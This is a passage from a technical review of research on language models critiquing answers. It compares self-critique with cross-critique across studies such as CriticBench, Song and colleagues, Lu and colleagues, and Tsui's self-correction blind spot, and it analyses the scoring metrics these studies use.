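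Self-critique improved with size on GSM8K but stayed close to chance at all five sizes on TruthfulQA. Every size did poorly on HumanEval, where even the largest model scored 54% on a pool of answers from several models. Luo and colleagues had expected code to be hard, because even experts struggle to tell whether a program works without running it.

Larger critics were generally good at judging smaller models' answers, which Luo and colleagues attribute to smaller models making more obvious errors. Saunders and colleagues had found the same pattern with human ratings. Luo and colleagues also conclude that self-critique is especially difficult, but they compare it with guessing, not with what the results for other pairs of critic and author would predict. In their main test, PaLM-2 models of medium size or smaller were close to chance on all three kinds of question. A critic that can barely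 judge any answer will also judge its own answers badly, so these results are weak evidence about whether self-critique is especially hard.

On TruthfulQA, the largest model did clearly better than chance at judging answers pooled from the small, medium and large models, but not at judging its own. If the two sets of questions were comparable, it must have judged the smaller models' answers better than its own, and this gap would appear only at the largest size. But the difficulty effect could explain the gap, since the largest model's errors may have been harder for any critic to detect.

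### False beliefs and calculation errors

Luo and colleagues suggest that self-critique improved on mathematics but not on misconceptions because the errors had different causes. In terms of the earlier distinction, most wrong answers on GSM8K were slips in reasoning or calculation, which a second check can catch, while wrong answers on TruthfulQA came largely from false beliefs.

They offer this as a hypothesis, and how they selected questions makes it less certain. For TruthfulQA, they kept questions on which the right answer appeared between about 0.35 and 2.8 times as often as the most common wrong answer. A model with a firm misconception would give the same wrong answer almost every time, so this filter would remove the question. If the self-critique test used the same filter, as seems likely, the models often gave the right answer to the questions on which their critiques failed. Those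 failures may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than a firm misconception.

The models' indecision alone cannot explain the difference between the tasks, because the GSM8K questions went through a similar filter. But a critic can check a mathematics answer by repeating the calculation, and may have nothing to work through when the question is about a popular myth. That would make mathematics answers easier to critique even if the models were equally unsure of both kinds of answer.

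Luo and colleagues also tried using self-critique to improve a majority vote among 64 answers to each GSM8K question. When the model was uncertain about a question, they discarded the answers it judged to be wrong before taking the vote. Accuracy rose from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM-2, from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4. On a test set of 1,319 questions, these gains amount to about 18, 7 and 5 more right answers. The gains did not consistently rise or fall with starting accuracy, since PaLM-2 gained the most and started between the other two models.

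### When a weaker model judges a stronger one's answers better

*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, February 2024) tested 17 critics on 3,825 answers. It is unrelated to Luo and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. The answers came from eight models, namely GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and three sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model. The 15 sets of questions covered mathematics, common sense, code, symbolic puzzles and tasks such as counting objects. The prompts for the main results did not identify the model that wrote each answer.

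The critique score was F1, which combines the share of wrong answers that the critic flags with the share of its flags that are justified. Random guessing would score about 51. The following table shows some of the scores across all authors' answers.

| Critic | Questions it answers correctly | Critique score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B chat | 34% | 42 |
| LLaMA-2 13B chat | 42% | 48 |
| LLaMA-2 70B chat | 52% | 60 |
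| Mistral 7B | 47% | 56 |
| LLaMA-2 70B base | 56% | 52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 60 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 86 |

Stronger models were better critics, and weaker models' answers were easier to judge. But some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers about as well as that model did, or better. Lin and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that weaker models may sometimes be better critics of a stronger model's work.

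The difficulty effect cannot explain this result, because both critics judged the same author's answers. The result could reflect a special weakness in self-critique or, more simply, a difference in general critique ability. Lin and colleagues rank models by how well they answer questions, and a model that answers less well can still be the better critic. In the table, Mistral 7B answers fewer questions correctly than the base version of LLaMA-2 70B but has a higher critique score. Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained for critique, scored 65, above GPT-3.5. Chance may also play a part, since there were fewer than 500 answers per author on average and many critics to compare.

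The finding that weaker authors are easier to judge has a different problem, which is that F1 depends on how many of an author's answers are wrong. Suppose a critic flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, whoever wrote them. If 60 of an author's 100 answers are wrong, the critic's F1 is 76. If only 20 are wrong, its F1 is 56, because a larger share of its flags fall on right answers. The stronger author looks harder to judge even though its errors are no harder to spot.

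### What a verdict score leaves out

Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers avoids this problem but hides how rare errors become as authors improve. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, whichever author it judges, so it always scores 75% on a balanced test. Among 1,000 answers from an author that is right half the time, it rejects 300 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so 86% of its rejections are justified. If the author is right 98% of the time, it rejects 12 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so only 11% of its rejections are justified.

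Luo and colleagues chose hard-to-spot errors from every author model, which probably removed many of the smaller models' most obvious mistakes. Their grid may therefore understate how much easier it is to check a small model's ordinary work than a large model's.

Answer keys and unit tests can also miss flaws in an answer. For one problem in Lin and colleagues' collection, the task is to write a program that keeps only the words whose length is a prime number. The submitted program checks only for lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 7, so it would wrongly drop an 11-letter word, but it passes all the tests. In another case, a model calculated that two machines would take 120 minutes to make ten yo-yos, then chose option C, which was 36 minutes and happened to be correct. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 and human reviewers to find such cases and marked both answers as wrong. Luo and colleagues relied on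 the tests and final answers, so a critic could lose points for noticing a real flaw.

A critic can also get credit for rejecting a wrong answer for a mistaken reason. *RealCritic* (2025) avoids this by scoring a critique on whether the corrected solution is right. When models critiqued their own solutions, the improvement from fixing wrong ones was typically below 5%, compared with 30 to 45% on GSM8K and ARC (a set of science questions) when they critiqued other models' solutions.

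Much of that difference may come from which questions the critic faces. A model critiquing its own wrong answers has just failed every one of those questions, but another model's wrong answers include many to questions the critic can solve. It can correct those by giving the answer it would have given anyway. This advantage can appear in a grid of critics and authors even when the two authors are equally accurate and their errors are equally subtle.

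*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) shows the problem in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Its reported accuracy and leniency imply that it accepted about 60% of its own wrong answers. It accepted only 31% of the hardest wrong answers supplied to it from elsewhere, and 2% of those unrelated to the question. When it changed a supplied answer, the new answer was right 83 to 89% of the time, which is consistent with the model having answered most of these questions correctly on its first attempt. The prompt also called the supplied answer "the candidate's answer", so the attribution effect may have contributed to the difference in acceptance rates.

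### Grids with newer models

Zhou and colleagues give the most detailed evidence for the difficulty effect. They tested 15 models, including three sizes each of Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on over 4,400 questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As authors became stronger, critics rejected a much smaller share of their wrong answers but accepted only slightly more of their right ones. Harder questions instead made critics less likely to accept right answers, but had no consistent effect on how well they caught errors.

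Stronger critics did not always make up for this. On questions of medium difficulty, critics improved steadily as their own ability to answer increased. On easy questions, stronger critics had little advantage, and on hard ones they had an advantage only above a certain level of ability. As models grow, self-critique could therefore improve on medium questions but improve little, or even get worse, on easy and hard ones.

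Studies of more recent models often find that they score lower when critiquing their own outputs than when critiquing other models' outputs, but this is not true of every model. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), three reasoning models were worse at judging their own long solutions than other models' solutions. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest difference, scoring 36% lower on its own solutions. This comparison does not adjust for how hard each model's errors were to find.

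*Hard2Verify* (2025) compares GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as step-by-step critics of their own and each other's solutions to difficult mathematics problems. All three caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude, the weakest of the three. Gemini caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. It also accepted 93% of its own correct steps, compared with 85% of GPT-5's. Gemini may therefore be more lenient towards its own work without being worse at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. Claude accepted most steps regardless of which model wrote them, so its high acceptance of its own work is weak evidence about self-critique.

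*TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, describes models as poor judges of their own proofs but competent judges of other models' proofs. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its checks were unanimous 93% of the time, so disagreement between them rarely gave a warning. When models judged each other's proofs, they ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one about 85 to 90% of the time. The size of the gap can't be calculated from these figures because they measure different things, and a unanimous verdict may be right.

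The regression in *Verification Mirage*, described earlier, directly estimates that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the critic had written it. A critic that would otherwise accept half of a set of wrong answers would accept 70 to 90% of them if they were its own. The regression adjusts for critic and author, but not for the fact that a critic's own errors are all on questions it has failed. The estimate therefore combines a general inability to answer those questions with a tendency to accept the same wrong answer the critic gave.

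There is much less evidence on how this penalty changes with size. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) finds that self-checking improved between the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, but performance did not rise consistently with size across model families. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters behaved differently from the similarly sized Qwen model. These results cover only self-critique, so they cannot show whether the gap between self-critique and cross-critique changed.

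Zhou and colleagues' grid includes the sizes and pairings needed to estimate the penalty within several families, but their main findings are about how strong the critic and author are, not whether they are the same model. Lu and colleagues compare self-critique with cross-critique using 37 models, and measure how much each improves the answers users receive.

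## Whether a check improves the final answers

A critic can give mostly correct verdicts without improving the final answers. Early studies of self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer and then rewrites it, often found no improvement when the model had no outside help such as unit tests. The sceptical papers that Lu and colleagues list include *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) and a critical survey of self-correction (Kamoi and colleagues, 2024).

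A failed self-correction is hard to interpret because the model may have missed the flaw, or found it and then written a worse answer. Most of the studies in this section avoid this problem by using the critic only to choose among answers the author model has already written, so any improvement comes from the critic's verdicts.

Verdict accuracy alone does not show whether such a filter helps. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. Such a model can still gain from checking itself. In the first section's invented example, the larger model's verdicts were right slightly less often than its answers, yet its check added 2.8 points.

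### What models gain by filtering their own answers

The generation-verification gap that Song and colleagues measure is the accuracy of the answers the critic keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers. For self-critique, they drew 128 answers to each question from a model and had the same model judge each answer once. They tried several kinds of check. In one, the critic wrote a short justification and then a score from 1 to 10. In another, it gave no justification, and they used the probability it assigned to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". They also ran knockout tournaments between pairs of answers. The main results come from base models.

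The table below shows the results for Qwen-2 on the GSM8K math questions when each model kept the answers it scored 8 or higher. The fourth column is the gain divided by the share of answers that were wrong.

| Size (parameters) | Accuracy without a check | Gain | Gain ÷ error rate | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 points | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 points | 5.4% | 10.0% |
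| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 points | 8.4% | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 points | 11.4% | 14.3% |

The study's best-known result, that the gap grows with pretraining compute, is about the last column. Song and colleagues found no clear trend in the gain itself. With this kind of check, the relative gap rose with model size in all six families they tested on GSM8K, except for a dip between the 4-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-1.5.

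The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the error rate on that question, then averages the results. This gives heavy weight to questions the model nearly always gets right. If 127 of 128 answers are right and the critic discards the wrong one, the relative gap on that question is 100%, although accuracy has risen by less than one point. Stronger models have more questions like this, so the relative gap could rise even if the critic doesn't improve. This doesn't explain the whole trend, because the simpler division in the fourth column also rises with size, as it does in the other five families, with the same exception.

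The kind of check mattered a great deal. When Qwen-1.5 14B kept only the fifth of its answers that it gave the highest probability of being correct, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5.6 points. With written scores, it rose by 1.7 points. Song and colleagues conclude that small models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B, cannot improve themselves in this way. Their figures are more mixed, since that model gained only 0.6 points with written scores but 3.4 points with the probability method.

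The trend was also less reliable in models trained further as chat assistants. The relative gap grew with size across three Llama-2 chat models, but not consistently across the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 or Qwen-2.5. Song and colleagues had expected noisier results from chat models because the further training differs between models and may already include a round of self-checking.

Two other tasks gave very different results. On Natural Questions, a trivia dataset, the Qwen-2 models' accuracy rose with size from 6.5% to 41.5%, but checking never added a full percentage point. The researchers used only the probability method here. That method added 2.4 to 5.3 points for the same four models on GSM8K, so a poor method is probably not the whole explanation. Still, a written check might have done somewhat better.

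On 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the share that Qwen-2 72B solved from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. Llama-3.1 70B improved from 1.7% to 7.2%, but Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B, which are just as large, did slightly worse with filtering than without it. Apparently, a model had to be large to benefit from filtering, though not all large models did.

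### Self-critique and cross-critique in 37 models

Lu and colleagues at New York University tested whether a model gains more from its own check or from another model's. Of their 37 models, 16 were base models and 21 had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Seven of the post-trained models were from Qwen2.5, six from Qwen3, four from Llama3 and four from DeepSeek.

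The questions came from nine sets:

- Mathematics: GSM8K and AIME, a competition for strong American school students
- Knowledge: common sense, graduate-level science, and two groups of subjects from a broad academic test
- Generated puzzles: 3-SAT, Sudoku with 12 empty cells, and multiplying two matrices with four rows and four columns

Each critic reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and the prompt always presented the answer as a student's. For each critic, the researchers averaged the scores separately for its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families. They then compared these averages with how well the critic solved the questions.

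| As the critic gets better at solving | Own answers | Same family | Other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| False acceptance rate | Rises | Rises | Falls slightly |
| Verifier gain | Does not rise | Rises slightly | Rises most |

Stronger models give more accurate verdicts on both their own answers and other models' answers. But they also accept a larger share of their own wrong answers, and their self-checks do not improve the final answers any more than weaker models' self-checks do. Lu and colleagues conclude that as models get stronger, they become less effective at checking themselves and more effective at checking models from other families.

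The results are less clear-cut when the models are ordered by parameter count within each family. Larger models consistently gave more accurate verdicts and rejected fewer right answers, but their false acceptance rate was often higher too, though not always. For the newer families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gains were largest when a model checked answers from another family, smaller when it checked another model in its own family, and minimal when it checked its own answers. The older Qwen2.5 and Llama3 models still gained something from checking themselves.

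Verifier gain is calculated assuming unlimited attempts, so the researchers also ran the procedure itself, called rejection sampling. The answering model kept trying until the critic accepted an answer, up to nine attempts. If the critic rejected all nine, the last one counted. The measured gains were noisy, but they were again smallest in self-critique, and they grew most clearly with the critic's ability when the two models came from different families. This test used only the three smallest post-trained models from each family, so it does not confirm the calculated gains for the largest ones.

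The division into families also separates some related models. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own reasoning model, R1, but when one of them checks a Qwen2.5 model, the pair counts as coming from different families. If related models share errors, such pairs would make cross-critique look slightly worse than it is between unrelated models.

### Why strong models gain little from checking themselves

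If critics accept errors because they reason like the author, they should accept more errors from authors whose solutions resemble their own. Lu and colleagues tested this with the same 12 models, using 24 pairs within a family and 108 across families. They used a separate program to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the two models' lists were on the same problems. Critics accepted more of the author's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar, both within and across families. The gain also fell as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a strong relationship.

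Model accuracy could explain part of this pattern. Two models that both solve a problem tend to write similar solutions, so the similar pairs probably include many accurate authors. Their solutions leave less room for improvement, and their errors are harder for any critic to find.

A second measure of similarity is less affected by this problem. It takes the probability the critic assigns to the author's text and subtracts that author's average across all critics, so accurate authors no longer count as more similar to every critic. The false acceptance rate still rose with similarity, with a slope of 0.459 for pairs from different families and 0.238 for pairs from the same family. The gain fell as similarity rose for pairs from different families (a slope of −0.183) but not for pairs from the same family (+0.043). There is therefore fairly good evidence that critics accept more wrong solutions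 when the solutions resemble their own, but the evidence that this reduces the gain comes only from pairs from different families.

Lu and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Post-training raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3, which learned to reason at length. The post-trained critics were less likely to reject right answers. But in self-critique they also accepted more wrong answers, and the gain fell. When they checked answers from other model families, the gain rose, especially for Qwen3.

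One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues hypothesize this about Qwen3 and DeepSeek. The hypothesis fits their description of the solutions, since DeepSeek's are long and include backtracking, while Llama3's are short and conventionally structured.

Unprompted checking could widen the gap between self-critique and cross-critique, as the earlier example with slips and false beliefs shows. In that example, the small model made 30 slips and 10 errors from false beliefs, and checking its own work caught 60% of the slips. If the model runs this check while solving and fixes the 18 slips it finds, its final answers contain 12 slips and 10 errors from false beliefs.

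| | No check while solving | Check while solving |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left for the critic | 40 | 22 |
| Caught in self-critique | 45% | 33% |
| Caught by another critic of equal skill | 52.5% | 46% |
| Gap | 7.5 points | 14 points |

A second check of the same kind finds fewer errors because the model has already removed many of the ones it can find, not because it has become worse at checking. The number found by the other critic falls less, because that critic can still catch errors that come from beliefs it does not share. The real effect may be larger, since slips that a model missed once are probably harder to find than the average slip.

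Lu and colleagues suggest that gains are also small because post-training makes a model's answers less varied. If a model gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, asking it to try again cannot help, however good the critic is. This could explain the small gains they found when they ran the procedure. It explains small calculated gains less well, because the formula pools the verdicts on all questions. A critic that rejected every answer to a question the model always gets wrong would raise the calculated gain, even though trying again would never produce a right answer. Less varied answers could still lower the calculated gain if the model reaches the same wrong answer when it checks and therefore accepts it.

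Self-critique gained little on any of the nine sets, whatever the type of task. Cross-critique gained more on GSM8K, AIME, 3-SAT and Sudoku than on the knowledge questions and matrix multiplication. For the knowledge questions, Lu and colleagues give the same reason that Song and colleagues give for their trivia result, which is that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. They add that there is no clear shortcut for checking a matrix product. Multiplying both sides by a random list of numbers and comparing the results is a shortcut known to computer scientists, but it would help only if the model used it.

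### How far the two studies disagree

Song and colleagues report that self-checking improves with scale, while Lu and colleagues report that strong models hardly benefit from it. Lu and colleagues attribute this apparent contradiction to the choice of models. Song and colleagues tested older families, which gained more from self-critique than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did in Lu and colleagues' study. Song and colleagues also used base models, which had not gone through the kind of post-training that lowered the gain from self-critique in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

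The studies also use different scores. Verifier gain corresponds to the absolute gap, for which Song and colleagues also found no clear trend with scale. They found that the gain rose relative to the room for improvement, a score that Lu and colleagues do not report. As models get larger, the gain could stay level or fall and still make up a growing share of the errors, because the number of errors also falls. The Qwen-2 models larger than 0.5 billion parameters roughly fit this pattern, with gains of 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1 points that were 5.4%, 8.4% and 11.4% of their error rates.

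### Correcting for the room to improve

The room for improvement also affects the finding that cross-critique's advantage widens as models get stronger. A stronger model makes fewer errors, so it has fewer left to catch when it checks itself. When it checks other families, the answers come from nearly the same models whichever critic is being tested. Lu and colleagues do not correct for this difference, and the calculations that follow are not theirs.

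Suppose a model checks answers and accepts 90% of right ones and 50% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Its own accuracy at answering questions later rises from 50% to 85%, but it gets no better or worse at judging answers. The other models whose answers it checks stay at 50% accuracy.

| | Gain from checking itself | Gain from checking others |
|---|---|---|
| Before (50% accurate) | 14.3 points | 14.3 points |
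| After (85% accurate) | 6.1 points | 14.3 points |

The 8-point difference appears even though the critic treats its own answers exactly like other models' answers. This effect must account for at least part of the widening that Lu and colleagues found. The same applies to their comparison of base and post-trained models, since post-training made Qwen3's answers much more accurate.

One correction is to divide the gain by the error rate of the model that wrote the answers. In the first section's example, the gain falls from 9.2 to 2.8 points, but as a share of the possible improvement it falls only from 23% to 18%.

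But dividing by the room for improvement overcorrects. In the table above, the critic's judgement never changed, yet its gain from checking itself rose from 29% of the room for improvement to 40%. A more accurate author gives the critic more right answers to accept, so the same rate of false acceptance leaves a smaller share of wrong answers among those accepted. The larger model in the first section's example would have achieved 33% of the possible improvement if it had accepted 60% of its wrong answers, as the smaller model did. It achieved 18% because it accepted 75% of them. Raw gains therefore exaggerate how much self-critique worsens with scale, but dividing them by the room for improvement can hide a real decline.

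The false acceptance rate avoids both problems because it is the share of wrong answers that the critic accepts, which does not depend on how many wrong answers there are. Its rise in self-critique is therefore better evidence against strong self-critics than the low gains are. The difficulty effect can still raise the rate, since a stronger author's errors are harder for any critic to find.

The results within families partly test this alternative. Among the four DeepSeek models, the smallest critic checks three larger models and the largest checks three smaller ones, so larger critics check weaker models. If only skill and difficulty mattered, the false acceptance rate should fall as the critic gets larger, but in the DeepSeek family it rose. Larger DeepSeek models might just be more lenient towards everyone, but across all the post-trained models, better solvers were slightly less likely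 to accept wrong answers from other families. The rise suggests that the family shares errors or ways of reasoning, although the evidence comes from only four models in one family.

A fairer comparison would take each model's answers and compare the gain from the model's own check with the gain from critics in other families that solve the questions about equally well. The room for improvement and the difficulty of the errors would then be the same, and only the critic would differ. Lu and colleagues collected results for the pairs of models this requires, but they averaged them by critic.

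### Strong authors gain little from any critic

Zhou and colleagues measured the gain from checking for each combination of their 15 models. Their results suggest that a strong author gains little from checking, whether it critiques its own answers or another model does. When the author was strong, GPT-4o improved the answers no more than Qwen2.5-7B did, and neither helped much. The same was true on the easiest and hardest questions. Easy questions leave little to correct, and on hard ones, as noted earlier, critics reject more of the right answers.

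Weaker models gained much more than stronger ones. With GPT-4o as the critic, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%. To see how this can happen, suppose that one model is right 60% of the time and another 70%, and that a critic accepts 90% of the right answers from both. It also accepts 20% of the weaker model's wrong answers and 30% of the stronger model's, because the stronger model's errors are subtler. The accepted answers are then 87.1% correct for the weaker model and 87.5% for the stronger one, so the gap falls from 10 points to 0.4.

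This also helps explain why a strong critic looks so useful in cross-critique, where most of the models it checks are weaker than it is. A strong model cannot count on gaining as much from a critic in another family, because its errors are fewer and subtler than those behind the average cross-family result. Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger critics alone will not overcome this limit.

The scoring method probably makes the gains on the hardest questions look smaller. When a critic rejected all 64 answers to a question, the question was scored at the author model's accuracy without a check, so a critic would get no credit for correctly rejecting 64 wrong answers. That is reasonable if the user needs an answer anyway, but it leaves out the value of a warning that none of the answers can be trusted.

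### More thorough self-checks and training on the results

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, obtained clear gains from self-critique in Qwen3, one of the two families for which Lu and colleagues found almost none. They used a far more demanding check. For each question, the model wrote eight answers and put each of them through three stages:

1. The model guesses the question from the answer alone, then judges whether its guess matches the real question.
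2. It checks the facts and the logic.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct.

The model repeated each stage five times, and an answer passed only if every verdict was favourable. Lee and Liang used the check in two ways. In one, the model checked its answers to each test question and returned one that passed. In the other, it checked its answers to a large set of practice questions and was trained on the answers that passed. It then answered each test question once, without a check. Neither procedure used correct answers, outside tools or another model.

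The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two mathematics competitions, AIME 2026 and the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Qwen3 size | Competition | Original model | Check at test time | Trained on checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | AIME | 9.7 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| 0.6 billion | HMMT | 6.7 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| 4 billion | AIME | 59.3 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
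| 4 billion | HMMT | 39.3 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
| 8 billion | AIME | 62.0 | 67.7 | 64.7 |
| 8 billion | HMMT | 42.3 | 47.0 | 48.7 |

The gains from checking at test time did not grow steadily with size. Averaged over the two competitions, they were 1.8, 7.4 and 5.2 points from the smallest model to the largest, or about 2%, 14% and 11% of the room for improvement. The smallest model gained least by either measure, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that very small models are poor at critiquing their own work. The difference between the two larger models is too small to mean much, because AIME has only 30 problems a year and a few points can depend on one or two of them, even averaged over ten runs.

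Training on checked answers also raised average scores in mathematics, science and programming at all three model sizes. The average gains, from the smallest model to the largest, were 3.2, 8.4 and 4.6 points in mathematics; 4.4, 5.6 and 2.7 in science; and 2.1, 4.2 and 5.0 in programming. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 16.7 points in mathematics for the 4-billion-parameter model, but this is the sum over the two competitions. Lee and Liang suggest that the smallest model struggled to write and recognise good solutions, while the largest could already solve many of the practice questions.

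The verdicts contributed to these results. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse than the original model on both tests after training on its unfiltered programming answers, and better after training on filtered ones. The design of the check mattered too. Asking a single question about correctness five times led to an average gain of 4.9 points in mathematics, compared with 8.4 for the three-stage version.

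Repeating the same check may not be enough. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge each answer 64 times and found that, for most answers, the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time. If a critic had an independent 75% chance of accepting a wrong answer on each attempt, requiring five favourable verdicts would cut this to 24%. But if it always accepts three quarters of wrong answers and always rejects the rest, five verdicts are no better than one. Asking a different question, such as which problem an answer seems to solve, is more likely to expose an error that the model would otherwise always accept.

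With the thorough check, a single test problem can take 168 calls to the model, 8 to write the answers and 160 to check them. The comparison does not include a majority vote among the eight answers, which would need no checking calls and might achieve part of the same gain. Lee and Liang's results show that self-critique can help a reasoning model, but they did not try a critic from another model family, so the results do not show whether cross-critique would have helped more.

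They trained each model in a single round. Song and colleagues repeated a similar cycle of filtering and training with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gain from self-checking fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. The 7-billion model's answers also became less varied. After training, it was more likely to find the right answer in one or a few attempts, but less likely to find it at least once in many attempts. This loss did not occur when the researchers filtered the answers with an answer key, but it did when the 72-billion model checked them, because that model accepted wrong answers to some questions and the smaller model learned to repeat them.

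## The same error presented as the model's own or as someone else's

Tsui isolates the attribution effect by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. A chat model can distinguish the two cases because markers in the text identify the speaker. One model explained that 1 + 1 is 2 when the user gave the answer as 3, but ended its turn without a correction when its own reply began with the same wrong answer.

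### How Tsui measured the blind spot

Tsui tested 14 open models, none of them working in a reasoning mode, on three sets of errors:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as C for the letter after A.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems, each with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems, with mistakes that a language model had made naturally.

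A model succeeded if it reached the right final answer despite the error, so the score combines finding the flaw with fixing it. Tsui then compared the success rates in the two positions:

Blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in the model's reply ÷ success with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means the model does equally well whether the error is in its own reply or in the user's message, and 1 means it never recovers from errors in its own reply. A negative value means it does better with errors in its own reply. For example, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Tsui had trained further succeeded on 36.3% of the GSM8K-SC problems when the error was in its own reply and 55.6% when it was in the user's message. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347, so its success rate was about a third lower when the errors appeared to be its own.

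The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. Most closed models don't let researchers write the start of a reply, but Tsui could test two from Anthropic. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but 42.7% of those in its own reply.

### Whether larger models have a smaller blind spot

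Tsui describes the blind spot as consistent across model families and scales. All 14 models have one on PRM800K-SC, but it ranges from 0.32 to 0.97. It falls most clearly with size between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the percentage of problems each model succeeded on. The last two rows come from a smaller test on logic puzzles.

| Test | 8B, user's error | 8B, own error | 8B blind spot | 70B, user's error | 70B, own error | 70B blind spot |
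|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7 | 13.6 | 0.829 | 99.3 | 53.8 | 0.458 |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2 | 1.9 | 0.971 | 88.4 | 27.5 | 0.689 |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1 | 2.0 | 0.889 | 35.9 | 24.6 | 0.317 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 24.6 | 7.3 | 0.703 | 93.1 | 12.7 | 0.864 |
| Logical deduction | 20.8 | 14.0 | 0.328 | 69.4 | 37.1 | 0.466 |

The larger model recovered from more of its "own" errors on every test. Its blind spot was smaller on the three main sets but larger on both logic tasks, where it improved much more on the user's errors than on its "own". The two models also come from different releases, so newer training may explain part of the difference.

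The blind spot is a ratio, so its trend can differ from that of the gap in percentage points. On GSM8K-SC, the blind spot fell by 0.28, but the gap between the two positions only fell from 63 points to 61. On the shuffled-objects task, the gap grew from 17 points to 80.

Tsui also reports success rates for other model families on PRM800K-SC, and the blind spots below are calculated from them. The Qwen3 models ran with reasoning mode off.

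| Model | User's error | Own error | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6% | 14.1% | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.2% | 15.4% | 0.748 |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.5% | 25.4% | 0.640 |
| Qwen3 30B (3B active) | 77.9% | 19.4% | 0.751 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.4% | 8.3% | 0.890 |
| Qwen3 235B (22B active) | 78.6% | 34.8% | 0.557 |

The two Qwen2.5 models are a fairer comparison than the Llama pair because they belong to the same release. A tenfold increase in size made no difference to their blind spots here, but on GSM8K-SC the larger model's blind spot was much smaller. The 7B model's was 0.788. The 72B model corrected 58.0% of the errors presented as its own, so its blind spot could not have exceeded 0.42 even if it had corrected every error presented as the user's. Among the Qwen3 models, the blind spot does not vary consistently with size.

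Across families, size looks like a better predictor. On PRM800K-SC, the six models with at least 70 billion parameters have an average blind spot of 0.49, compared with 0.83 for the eight smaller ones. But these models also differ in developer, age and training, and Tsui's other experiments suggest that training matters a lot.

### Why models leave their own errors uncorrected

Tsui's main explanation is that training data rarely includes replies that contain a mistake and then its correction. People who write example answers usually submit polished ones, and synthetic examples imitate them. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in several training datasets. In five ordinary collections of example answers, the median answer contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170, though these texts are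 much longer, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, more than 98% of which were not about mathematics. The model's blind spots on the three main sets fell from 0.829 to 0.088, from 0.971 to 0.347, and from 0.889 to 0.212, an average reduction of 76.0%. A small part of this reduction occurred because the model got worse at correcting the user's errors. On GSM8K-SC, its success rate on those errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. If that rate had stayed the same, the blind spot would have been 0.443 instead of 0.347.

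DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, trained on 600,000 reasoning examples, had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average than the Llama models Tsui compared them with. The 70B version had blind spots of 0.113, −0.031 and −0.050 on the three sets. The 8B version had blind spots of 0.490, 0.134 and 0.005, so it still left many trivial errors in its own reply. Other reasoning models also had small or negative blind spots, which fits the earlier suggestion that such models check their work while solving a problem.

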